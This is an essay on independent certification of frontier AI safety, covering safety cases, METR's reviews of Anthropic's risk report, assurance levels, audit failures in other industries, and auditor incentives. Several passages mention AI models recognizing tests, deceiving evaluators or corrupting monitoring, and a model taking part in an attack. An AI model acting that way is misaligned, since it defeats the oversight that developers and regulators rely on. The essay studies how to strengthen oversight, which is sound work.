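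This layout lets readers criticize particular steps. Anthropic supports the claim that undetected pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behavior, the way it trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. It says two of these imply that such misalignment is "unlikely" and the other two that it is "somewhat unlikely," so the conclusion is stronger than what any one of them implies.

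Combining separate pieces of evidence can be legitimate, because together they can support a conclusion more strongly than any one of them alone. If each of four independent lines of evidence cut the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of three, together they would cut them by a factor of 81. But if all four depended on tests that a misaligned model could recognize, together they might be little stronger than one. Anthropic lists the possibility that models recognize tests more often than it believes among the section's limitations, so a reviewer should ask how strong each line of evidence would be if that were true.

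Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment. Claude may well catch errors that people miss, but the argument is about whether Claude models can be trusted, so its approval can't count as independent support.

### What the outside reviewers saw

METR has reviewed two sections of the August report, with very different levels of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's October review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments, but didn't alter any conclusion. Reviewers with this access can find gaps in the reasoning, but they have to rely on the developer's account of the evidence.

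The second review covered the risk that AI will speed up AI research until people can no longer manage the consequences. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

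METR accepted the conclusion about risk but doubted an important part of the company's account of how close the danger was. A single pass or fail would have hidden that doubt. A customer asking whether the July models were safe could be somewhat reassured by the review, but an official deciding how soon to prepare for stronger models should pay more attention to the disagreement.

Readers outside METR and Anthropic can't retrace most of the reasoning. METR published a wider study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not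 discuss. It also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The secrecy may be justified, since publishing the details could increase the risk under review. But the public then has to trust the reviewers' judgment on the points other experts might have disputed, so readers have reason to ask how much the reviewers saw and for how long.

### Four levels of assurance

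To answer that question, Brundage and colleagues propose a scale they call AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level includes the access of the levels below it.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What assessors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks; several versions of the model, the ability to switch some filters off, and a few internal documents | In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; differences between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
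| AAL-2, moderate | Months; detailed internal records, samples of logs, staff interviews, and the ability to remove every safeguard | We reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its own release procedure | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any decision | We can see all major training runs, and there were no undisclosed ones above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
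| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware inspections, and several independent teams that can arrive at short notice | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion unknown even to well-funded designers of the checks |

At AAL-1, assessors mostly believe what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, including checks that the model they tested is the one customers use. They also verify most or all of the company's safety case, but they still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them and that their samples are representative. At AAL-3, assessors drop most of that trust, and someone other than the company must pay for the work. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

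Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They say the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are not yet technically and organizationally feasible. In January 2026, they guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if significant investment began soon. Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the upper levels. These are small sums for a company with billions in revenue, so a shortage of skilled people or of willingness to grant access is probably a bigger obstacle than money.

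On this scale, the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues would fall short of AAL-1, because they read Anthropic's report but didn't test its models for the review. The review still has value, but this limits what anyone should conclude from it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has since begun giving a METR team employee-like access.

### Why a grade may be more honest than a pass

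Suppose two IVOs each look for a serious flaw in a developer's safeguards and find none. One spent three weeks using the model, and the other spent nine months with access to logs, staff and unfiltered versions of it. If both simply certify the safeguards as "adequate," a customer can't tell from the certificates which search was more thorough.

A clean short review and a clean long review should affect the customer's confidence very differently. If, for example, 20 percent of such safeguards have a serious flaw, and the short review would find it 40 percent of the time and the long one 90 percent, then the chance that a flaw remains is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.80), or about 13 percent, after a clean short review and 0.02/(0.02 + 0.80), or about 2.4 percent, after a clean long one. Nobody knows the real percentages for frontier AI, but readers can at least learn from an assurance level which kind of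 review took place.

A grade also lets an assessor report its findings without claiming more than the science supports. Under a pass-or-fail rule, an IVO that can't rule out a flaw must either withhold a certificate the developer may deserve or grant one that overstates what the IVO knows. Brundage and colleagues propose that assessors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. Otherwise, a developer could hide its weakest system and accept a slightly lower grade.

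The main danger is that people will mistake the level of assurance for a level of safety. A thorough AAL-3 audit could leave little doubt that a company's safeguards are terrible. A certificate should therefore state both the finding and the level, and an advertisement that mentioned only the level would be misleading.

Someone must still decide whether the model can be released. A regulator could require AAL-2 before the release of any model that crosses a dangerous-capability threshold, but it would also have to say which findings at that level are good enough. Grading makes the remaining doubt visible to whoever decides, but they have to judge for themselves how much to tolerate.

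### Arguments written to persuade

The developer chooses the argument's claims, evidence and order, and it usually wants to release the model. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She would have them look for ways it could be unsafe. A long, well-organized document may even make a weak conclusion harder to challenge, because reviewers spend the time they have checking details the developer selected.

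A certifier could reduce this problem by paying a second team to write the opposing case. In the biology example, that team would try to show that the annual risk exceeds 1 in 10,000, using the same evidence and anything else it could find. The IVO would have to explain why it rejected the team's strongest points. At AAL-2, the IVO could also rerun a sample of the developer's tests to check whether the company had reported only favorable results. None of this would help much with a danger that both teams failed to imagine.

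### The Nimrod's paper exercise

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, soon after refueling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer who investigated for the British government, concluded in the Nimrod Review (2009) that fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct, a danger that had been present in the design for decades.

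The Ministry of Defence and its contractors had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before the crash. It was supposed to find this sort of hazard. But they assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems, which did most of the analysis, left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and about 30 percent "unclassified." QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the project's approval without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave found that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

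Frontier developers could easily make the same assumption. A company that has released ten models without a catastrophe may regard the argument for the eleventh as a formality, although that record is very weak evidence about a rare event. The Nimrod had an outside reviewer, so having one wouldn't necessarily help.

Haddon-Cave still supported safety cases, but he wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by people who knew the system. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that writers would start by looking for danger. A certifier of frontier AI could follow this advice by refusing any case with an unresolved major hazard and by requiring named reviewers to record which evidence they had examined themselves. It could also question the engineers who run the safeguards, who should be able to explain the argument without consulting the document.

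### Whether reviewers would agree

Industries have long relied on safety cases, but there is little direct evidence on how consistently experts judge them. Some researchers have proposed formulas that turn an expert's confidence in each claim into an overall score. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined these methods in 2017. They found little evidence that any was trustworthy and showed that the methods could produce implausible results.

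Peer review offers a rough comparison. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two separate committees judge the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Safety reviewers might agree more often, because they wouldn't have to judge whether work is new and interesting or fill a limited number of places. But they would have to estimate the risk of events that have never happened. The disagreement between METR and Anthropic over the early-warning threshold suggests that reviewers with access to much of the same evidence won't always agree.

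Before regulators depend on safety cases, they could measure how reliably IVOs review them. They could give the same anonymized case to several IVOs and compare their separate judgments of each claim. They could also plant a few errors in the case, such as a test of the wrong version of a model, and count how many each IVO finds. IVOs that routinely miss planted errors shouldn't have a license, and regulators shouldn't yet base certification on claims that good IVOs keep disagreeing about.

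### How concrete and how meaningful

A rule that a developer must have a safety case is concrete, but like a rule that it must have a policy, it can be met without reducing risk. The RAF's Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, yet one caught fire and crashed in 2006. A rule that the case must convince an expert is more closely tied to risk, but the outcome then depends on which expert the developer hires.

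A better criterion would require every case to include a top claim with a stated level of risk, the evidence for each step, the assumptions, the best opposing argument, and the events that would invalidate the conclusion. Assessors could check consistently whether these parts were present and whether the evidence was genuine. They would still disagree about some of the inferences, so the IVO should give a verdict and a level of assurance for each claim.

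In the biology example, the IVO could report at AAL-2 that it had confirmed the tests of the filters and the monitoring, but had no way to check the assumption that no major intelligence service would try to steal the weights. It could add that it rejected the developer's assumption that defeating the filters and avoiding detection are unrelated skills, and that under plausible alternatives the annual risk ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200. On that evidence it shouldn't certify the top claim. The developer would know which step to work on, and a regulator could decide whether to allow a limited release to vetted biologists in the meantime.

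## When does certification turn into box-ticking?

The Nimrod's safety case became a paper exercise, and certification has failed in similar ways in hiring, pollution control and factory management. Researchers have measured the size of some of these failures. The causes are mostly ordinary incentives that AI developers and their certifiers would share.

### A number anyone can check

In July 2023 New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software that makes or guides decisions. An employer that uses such software to screen job candidates must hire an independent auditor every year and post a summary of the results. The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. If the software advances 50 percent of men and 42 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.42/0.50, or 0.84. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a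 sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

This criterion is unusually concrete, because two auditors with the same data will get the same ratio, but it is also narrow. The ratios cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so software that rejected every applicant over 50 could still have perfect ratios. They also don't measure whether the software picks people who can do the job. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, because small samples give unreliable ratios. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, found that published audits omitted a fifth of their ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

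A certifier of frontier AI would face the same temptation. Counting how many of 1,000 dangerous questions a model refuses is cheap, and the count is easy to defend if someone sues. Paying specialists to attack the safeguards for 200 hours costs far more, and people may disagree about what the result means. If a criterion accepts either kind of evidence, most developers will presumably choose the refusal count.

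### Letting employers decide whether the law applies

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates.

Nobody can tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer with no posted audit might not use such software, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its use, or might be ignoring the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't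 apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its software wasn't the kind the law covers.

The published results were also suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Their lawyers may have advised against posting. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 a year, but a bad ratio on a public website could help rejected applicants win a much larger sum in a discrimination case. The researchers couldn't prove that employers were hiding bad results, though hiding them would produce this pattern.

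Enforcement did little to change the calculation. The city's consumer and worker protection agency relied on complaints, but 75 percent of state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the agency had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same 32 companies. The agency had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the state's recommendations.

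The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* says the law's scope appears too narrow to have changed employers' behavior much. A frontier developer could similarly narrow the scope of a certificate. It might ask an IVO to examine its public chatbot, but not the version with weaker filters that it supplies to selected partners or the stronger model that its own staff use. The certificate would be accurate, but most readers would assume it covered the whole company.

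### Certificates without the practice

A company can also meet every requirement on paper and change little else. A 2011 study compared facilities with and without a certificate under ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001. As a group, the certified facilities performed no better environmentally than the others. Those that had implemented the standard thoroughly did perform better than uncertified ones, but those that had implemented it poorly did not. Both held the same certificate, so a customer or regulator couldn't use it to tell them apart. A certificate can still help on average if enough of its holders take it seriously, which is consistent with the evidence that certified workplaces had fewer injuries.

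Paperwork also takes staff time away from safety work. Suppose a developer has 20 safety specialists, and preparing for certification occupies four of them full time. The other 16 would have to become 25 percent more effective to get as much safety work done as before. A good process might achieve that by showing them where to look, but one that mostly requires documents probably won't. Scarce specialists in biology or security may have to write those documents.

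At worst, nobody does the work that the documents describe. In March 2026 an anonymous group of former customers accused Delve, an American start-up that sells automated compliance, of producing fake evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them (DeepDelver 2026, *Delve*). Many of Delve's customers wanted a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor describes and tests a company's controls over its data. The group says it compared 494 reports and found 493 nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors, as Corporate Compliance Insights recounts.

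These accusations come from anonymous critics, not from a court or regulator. Delve replied that it is an automation platform that gives templates to auditors, and Accorp, one of the audit firms involved in the dispute, denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the consultancy Development Corporate. Similar wording proves little by itself, since honest auditors reuse templates too. The group also alleges that the auditors' conclusions existed before anyone had done the tests, which would be much more serious if true. Whether or not the accusations are true, each customer had seen only its own report, so the similarities became visible only when someone compared hundreds of reports.

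### Auditors who need the client

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 its most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which visits three times and measures air and water pollutants. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, but the rules already contained several sensible protections. Audit teams had to renew certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify a firm that filed false reports.

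*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run with the state's regulator to test a different arrangement. The researchers randomly moved about half of 473 plants around two large cities to the new system for two years.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who picked the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
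| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Typical fee | About $500 | About $900, fixed in advance |
| Second measurement by another team | None that the auditor expected | One reading in five, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of about $700 to $1,050 depending on how well the readings matched the second team's |

A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about $800 to carry out, more than the ordinary fee, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. When engineers from independent colleges measured the same pollutants at the same outlets, they found that 29 percent of the ordinary audits had falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. Many false readings were just inside the limit, where they would attract little attention. For airborne particles, auditors reported that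 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit, when 59 percent did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

The reform reduced false reports of compliance by 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same season and reported more truthfully at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. In response, the plants cut their pollution by 28 percent, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that in 2015 the state adopted random assignment everywhere, using software so that neither auditors nor officials can influence who audits whom.

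Client payment seems to affect well-paid professionals too, so it could affect AI evaluators even if they have stronger professional standards and more to lose than Gujarat's auditors, who measured smoke and wastewater for a few hundred dollars. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

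Developers could benefit from choosing their IVO even if every IVO were honest. Suppose five honest IVOs each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model. A developer assigned to one of them has a 10 percent chance of getting an undeserved certificate. If the developer can consult all five before choosing, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one would approve the model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. The developer may sincerely believe that it has found the one IVO that understands its model.

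### When the document has its own legal value

The law can make these problems worse by rewarding developers for holding a certificate. Under the first version of SB 813, a certificate alone would have defeated most injury claims against a developer. Suppose a strict IVO would have required $20 million of extra safeguards and a lenient one would have required none. Both certificates would have given the same protection, so a developer interested only in money would have saved $20 million by choosing the lenient IVO.

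Local Law 144 created the opposite incentive. Employers were unlikely to be fined for publishing nothing, but publishing an honest, unfavorable audit gave evidence to anyone who wanted to sue them. In both cases, a lawyer could improve the company's legal position without anyone making the product safer or fairer.

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes the same thing in computer security. After some cyberattacks, insurers have supplied lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because a written account of what went wrong could be evidence of negligence. The company becomes harder to sue, but its engineers don't learn how the attackers got in. An IVO that found a serious flaw in a model could come under similar pressure to report it orally rather than in writing.

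### Choosing and paying an IVO

Under most current American proposals, frontier developers would typically select and pay the IVOs that certify them, as Gujarat factories did with their auditors before the reform. An essay in AI Frontiers, republished by the Institute for Law and AI, calls this a key design flaw. An IVO with high standards could lose business to one with lower standards. The problem already exists without licenses. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, points out that many assessors are small organizations that can easily become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate.

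Legislators have mainly responded by requiring that the fee not depend on the result, as SB 813 does for IVOs and the July text of the FRONTIER Act does for compliance auditors. This stops a client from paying more for a favorable report, but the client can still decline to renew the contract after an unfavorable one. If an IVO has five clients that each pay $2 million a year, an unwelcome report could cost it a fifth of its income, even though the fee for that report was fixed in advance.

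Auditors can be trustworthy even when their clients pay them. Companies pay the accountants who audit them, and most company accounts are reasonably reliable. But a company that invents profits eventually runs short of cash, and its investors then sue the accountants. An IVO, by contrast, may never learn that it overlooked a weakness in safeguards against biological misuse, and the FRONTIER Act would protect it from most lawsuits if that weakness led to a catastrophe.

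### Insurers as the checkers

The essay's alternative is to require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a developer's risk, so it has a reason to check carefully, whoever pays the premium. Trout (2024) sketched one such scheme, in which every developer training a model above a certain size would pay a risk-based fee for each training run. The fee would depend on "effective compute," which adjusts computing power for better algorithms. Such a fee is fairly easy to administer, but two developers using the same effective compute would pay the same amount, even if only one of them had good safeguards.

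In the 2026 article, Trout, who by then worked for a company that sells AI insurance, gives examples of insurers making a technology safer. They funded crash ratings for cars and standards for electrical equipment, and their engineers helped halve American workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945. Trout accepts that insurers may price individual AI systems badly but thinks premiums would still discourage reckless growth, because a company would pay more as it deployed more.

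Trout also argues that insurers are good at pricing catastrophes when they know they are covering them. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. Trout considers the insurers' figure about right, but that depends on what counts as serious. Severe core damage has happened about once per 4,000 reactor-years worldwide. By that measure, the insurers overestimated the risk about tenfold and the government underestimated it about fivefold. The insurers erred on the safer side, but the comparison is weaker evidence of skill than it first appears.

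The larger difficulty is that insurance would cover only a small fraction of the harm from a catastrophe. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) says that OpenAI can reportedly buy only about $300 million of cover, and that specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million. US government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so an attack that killed 100,000 people would do about $1.3 trillion of harm. If the chance of such an attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected harm is $1.3 billion a year, but an insurer with a $300 million limit expects to lose only $300,000 a year. The insurer would lose no more if 100,000 people died than if 25 did. A premium based on that $300,000 would give the developer almost no reason to buy better safeguards.

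Insurers can't simply raise the limit, because one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once, and insurers depend on most customers not claiming in the same year. Many are leaving the market instead. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. CSIS proposes that the federal government cover the largest losses, as it partly does for terrorism. That would make compensation more certain, but it would return the worst risks to taxpayers and leave the insurer with little stake in them.

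American nuclear operators have a partial solution. If an accident costs more than an operator's own insurance covers, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor and about $16 billion in total. Each owner therefore has a reason to care how the others run their plants. For similar reasons, Trout would like AI developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. It could pool knowledge and put pressure on its most careless member. But its members would all have an interest in playing down a danger the whole industry shares, and they would again be writing their own standards.

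Mandatory insurance wouldn't remove the need for IVOs either. CSIS thinks the deepest problem is that insurers can't see how a developer controls its risks, and it wants governments to license IVOs to inform them. If the insurer hired the IVO, a lenient report would at least cost the IVO's client money. Having insurers hire IVOs could work well for fraud, privacy breaches and bad medical advice, where losses are frequent and fit within the policy. For a mass-casualty attack, the insurer would care only about the first few hundred million dollars of losses, because the policy wouldn't cover the rest.

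### Assessors inside the companies

Two developers have let assessors in without waiting for a law. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

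This access addresses problems that payment rules can't. An assessor who can read internal messages and talk to engineers is much harder to mislead with well-prepared documents. The right to publish also gives the assessor some protection against a company that would prefer to ignore a bad finding. But the redactions may remove what other experts most need, as they did in METR's October study of how AI was accelerating research at Anthropic.

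The comparison with banks makes the AI assessors seem more independent than they are. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't dismiss them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their assessors and negotiated the terms. Even government supervision has been weakened by letting firms choose their regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American lenders could change regulators by changing the type of license they held. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Congress abolished the agency after the crisis.

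Developers can also make assessors dependent on them without paying a fee. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to run OpenAI's models when it investigated the security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. The model METR used was from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. Free credits don't reward any particular conclusion, so they are less worrying than a fee tied to the result. But $400,000 is as much as Brundage and colleagues would expect an entire AAL-1 assessment to cost. If only the company under investigation can make an inquiry affordable, that company has a lot of influence over which inquiries happen and how thorough they are.

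### Design features that the evidence supports

The Gujarat experiment tested its changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed, though Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that the accuracy payments helped on their own. They also explain why each part depends on the others. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. And an auditor assigned at random to a job that pays less than it costs will skip some of the work. A legislature that copied only the cheapest part shouldn't expect the same results.

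For frontier AI, a public agency could keep a list of IVOs qualified in each subject and draw one at random for each assessment. Developers would pay into a common fund. If twelve developers contributed $2 million each a year, the fund would raise $24 million, enough to assess all of them at AAL-2 for around $1.5 million each, with $6 million left for repeat tests and computing credits. Frontier systems take months to understand, so the agency might assign an IVO for two or three years at a time. Random assignment would make little difference until there are several competent IVOs to choose from, and some subjects may have only one or two at first.

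The repeat tests should cover work that has a right answer. In the biology example, a second team could check which version of the filters the specialists had attacked and rerun a fifth of their attempts. It would find that the specialists had spent only 50 of their 200 hours on the filters customers would use. The agency could reasonably cut the fee of an IVO that had missed this. It shouldn't pay IVOs according to how closely their estimates of catastrophic risk match a second team's, because that would give IVOs a reason to guess what everyone else would say.

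Whoever runs the scheme should decide its scope and keep the records. New York left both to employers, so nobody knows how many broke the law. An agency could require each certificate to list every version of a model that the developer uses or supplies, and to identify those the IVO didn't examine. It could also require developers to disclose every IVO they had approached, and IVOs to file all their reports, including those a client would rather keep private. Officials could then look for copied text, results that cluster just above the passing mark, and IVOs that never find anything wrong. California's law doesn't require IVOs to give the state their findings, so its agency couldn't make these comparisons.

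If legislators still let developers choose their IVO, they could discourage them from dismissing a strict one. An American public company that changes its auditor must announce this within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over its accounts, and the departing auditor must state whether it agrees with the company's version. Legislators could impose the same duty on a developer that replaces its IVO after a bad report.

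## How should criteria change as knowledge improves?

Even an IVO chosen at random and paid from a common fund could carefully apply an outdated test. Anthropic plans to drop its DNA-design task and OpenAI has retired saturated tests, so a list of required tests written in 2024 would already need revision. A criterion's effect can also change while its wording stays the same. Suppose a rule requires safeguards to withstand 200 hours of attack by specialists, and new tools then make each hour of an attacker's work four times as productive. If the specialists must use the old tools, safeguards that pass may last only 50 hours against a real attacker with the new ones. Letting the specialists use the new tools makes the rule much more demanding.

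### The clauses in the American texts

The simplest remedy is a scheduled review. Under the signed SB 813, as GovBuddy reproduces it, California's agency must "regularly" review its criteria for designating IVOs and revise them to reflect changes in law, technology, industry standards and best practices. The June draft had required a review at least once a year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed that deadline so that the planned commission wouldn't be constantly reviewing its standards as they multiplied. That worry was reasonable for a body with many standards, but the final law gave the agency much less to maintain and still kept the looser wording. The agency could therefore wait three years between reviews and argue that it was complying.

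The July U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to review the minimum requirements for developers' frameworks at least once a year. But the clause on licensing IVOs, which also covers minimum requirements for their assessments, sets a deadline only for the first rules and no date for reviewing them.

A law can also avoid naming a test by requiring whatever is best at the time. German law requires nuclear operators to take precautions that match the current state of science and technology. In 1978 Germany's constitutional court upheld this wording, partly because a fixed rule would have hindered protection. If a necessary precaution isn't yet technically possible, the authorities must refuse the license. AI rules that refer to best practice are less strict. The FRONTIER Act would have developers explain how they incorporate "widely-accepted"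 practices, which are usually older than the best ones, and even the best don't yet prevent universal jailbreaks.

When a US federal regulation incorporates a private standard, it can adopt only a particular edition, and later editions don't apply until the agency amends the regulation. The Under Secretary therefore couldn't require developers to pass whatever tests an outside body had published most recently.

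Delegating the methods to IVOs avoids this problem. Applicants for a federal license would have to explain how their benchmarks and methods will keep pace with "technological and organizational changes" in frontier development. An IVO could replace a bad test without waiting for a new regulation, a flexibility that King praises in the bill. If technology made an IVO's methods obsolete, the Under Secretary would have to revoke its license. Expert panels on particular risks could advise on that decision.

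Revocation is a severe penalty for using an old test. It would leave the IVO's clients looking for another IVO, so officials might hesitate to call anything obsolete. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to make rules on when an IVO must take corrective action. Those rules could define "obsolete" and give an IVO, say, 60 days to update its methods before revocation. A test might count as obsolete for ruling out a dangerous ability once every current frontier model passes it, which two officials could check and agree on.

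California would be slow to learn about changed methods because an IVO's first annual report comes no sooner than 12 months after its designation. An IVO could replace its hardest test in the first week and not have to tell the state for most of a year.

When an IVO's designation expires, the IVO has to show that it still deserves one, whereas without an end date the agency needs grounds to withdraw it. The January 2026 draft of SB 813 gave designations a three-year term, and the signed law has none. For a certificate about a model, the automatic lapse that Brundage and colleagues propose would work better than a fixed date.

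Incidents are another reason to revise the criteria. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident. The Under Secretary would also have to review developers' incident reports and send Congress an anonymized summary every year, starting by January 2028. But these clauses concern the developer involved and the public record, and don't require the Under Secretary to ask whether the incident exposed a fault in the criteria. Aviation has a useful mechanism for this. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't write safety rules. When it recommends one, the Secretary of Transportation must respond within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal.

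Without such a mechanism, revision depends on politicians' attention. After the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, Representative Subramanyam sought language on containment. According to Kelley, he also sought a committee session in September to amend the bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the original bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The last method is to pilot a criterion before certification depends on it. The June draft of SB 813 would have let the commission run voluntary pilots to test whether its standards worked. The signed law omits that clause, but Connecticut's pilot may supply some of the same evidence. A useful pilot would have several IVOs apply a new test to the same models, with no consequences for the developers. The organizers would decide beforehand how much disagreement among the IVOs and how many false alarms would make them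 reject the test.

### How the European code changes

The procedure for updating the EU's code of practice is slower than the procedures for updating the documents that developers write under it. The AI Act requires the EU's AI Office to encourage and facilitate review of the code "as appropriate," particularly as technical standards emerge. Developers can rely on the code to show compliance until a formal European standard replaces it. Nearly 1,000 people took part in drafting the code, which took more than nine months and missed its legal deadline. A full revision by the same method could take as long.

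A signatory must keep its framework "state-of-the-art," which the code defines as going beyond best practice. It must assess the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. For its most capable models, the signatory must also update its safety report to the AI Office at least every six months. Exceptions include models that haven't changed and models that a more capable one will replace within a month.

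This is a better record of revisions than California requires, and an official could use it to spot a weakened commitment. But the developer still writes the revisions, and if every developer lowered its standards at about the same time, the phrase "state-of-the-art" might not prevent it.

### How Euro NCAP raises its standards

Euro NCAP, a program backed by European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings. It has been tightening its safety criteria for almost 30 years. When the first results appeared in February 1997, carmakers objected that the criteria were too severe for any car to earn four stars, but a Volvo earned four that July.

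Euro NCAP now revises its tests about every three years and announces the main changes well ahead. It set out its plans for the 2026 tests in 2022. It has also tried out new requirements in stages. From 2010 it gave separate awards to promising technologies, including automatic emergency braking, and in 2014 it began counting emergency braking toward a car's star rating. A 2015 study of crashes in several countries found that cars with low-speed emergency braking had 38 percent fewer rear-end collisions.

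The same car can therefore earn very different ratings in different years. In 2005, the Fiat Punto received five stars for protecting adults. It was still on sale in 2017, when Euro NCAP tested it again and it became the first car to receive no stars. Fiat had changed the car little, but Euro NCAP had since combined its separate ratings into one and added points for driver assistance, on which the Punto scored zero. Euro NCAP puts a year on every rating so that buyers don't treat five stars from 2005 as equal to five from 2017.

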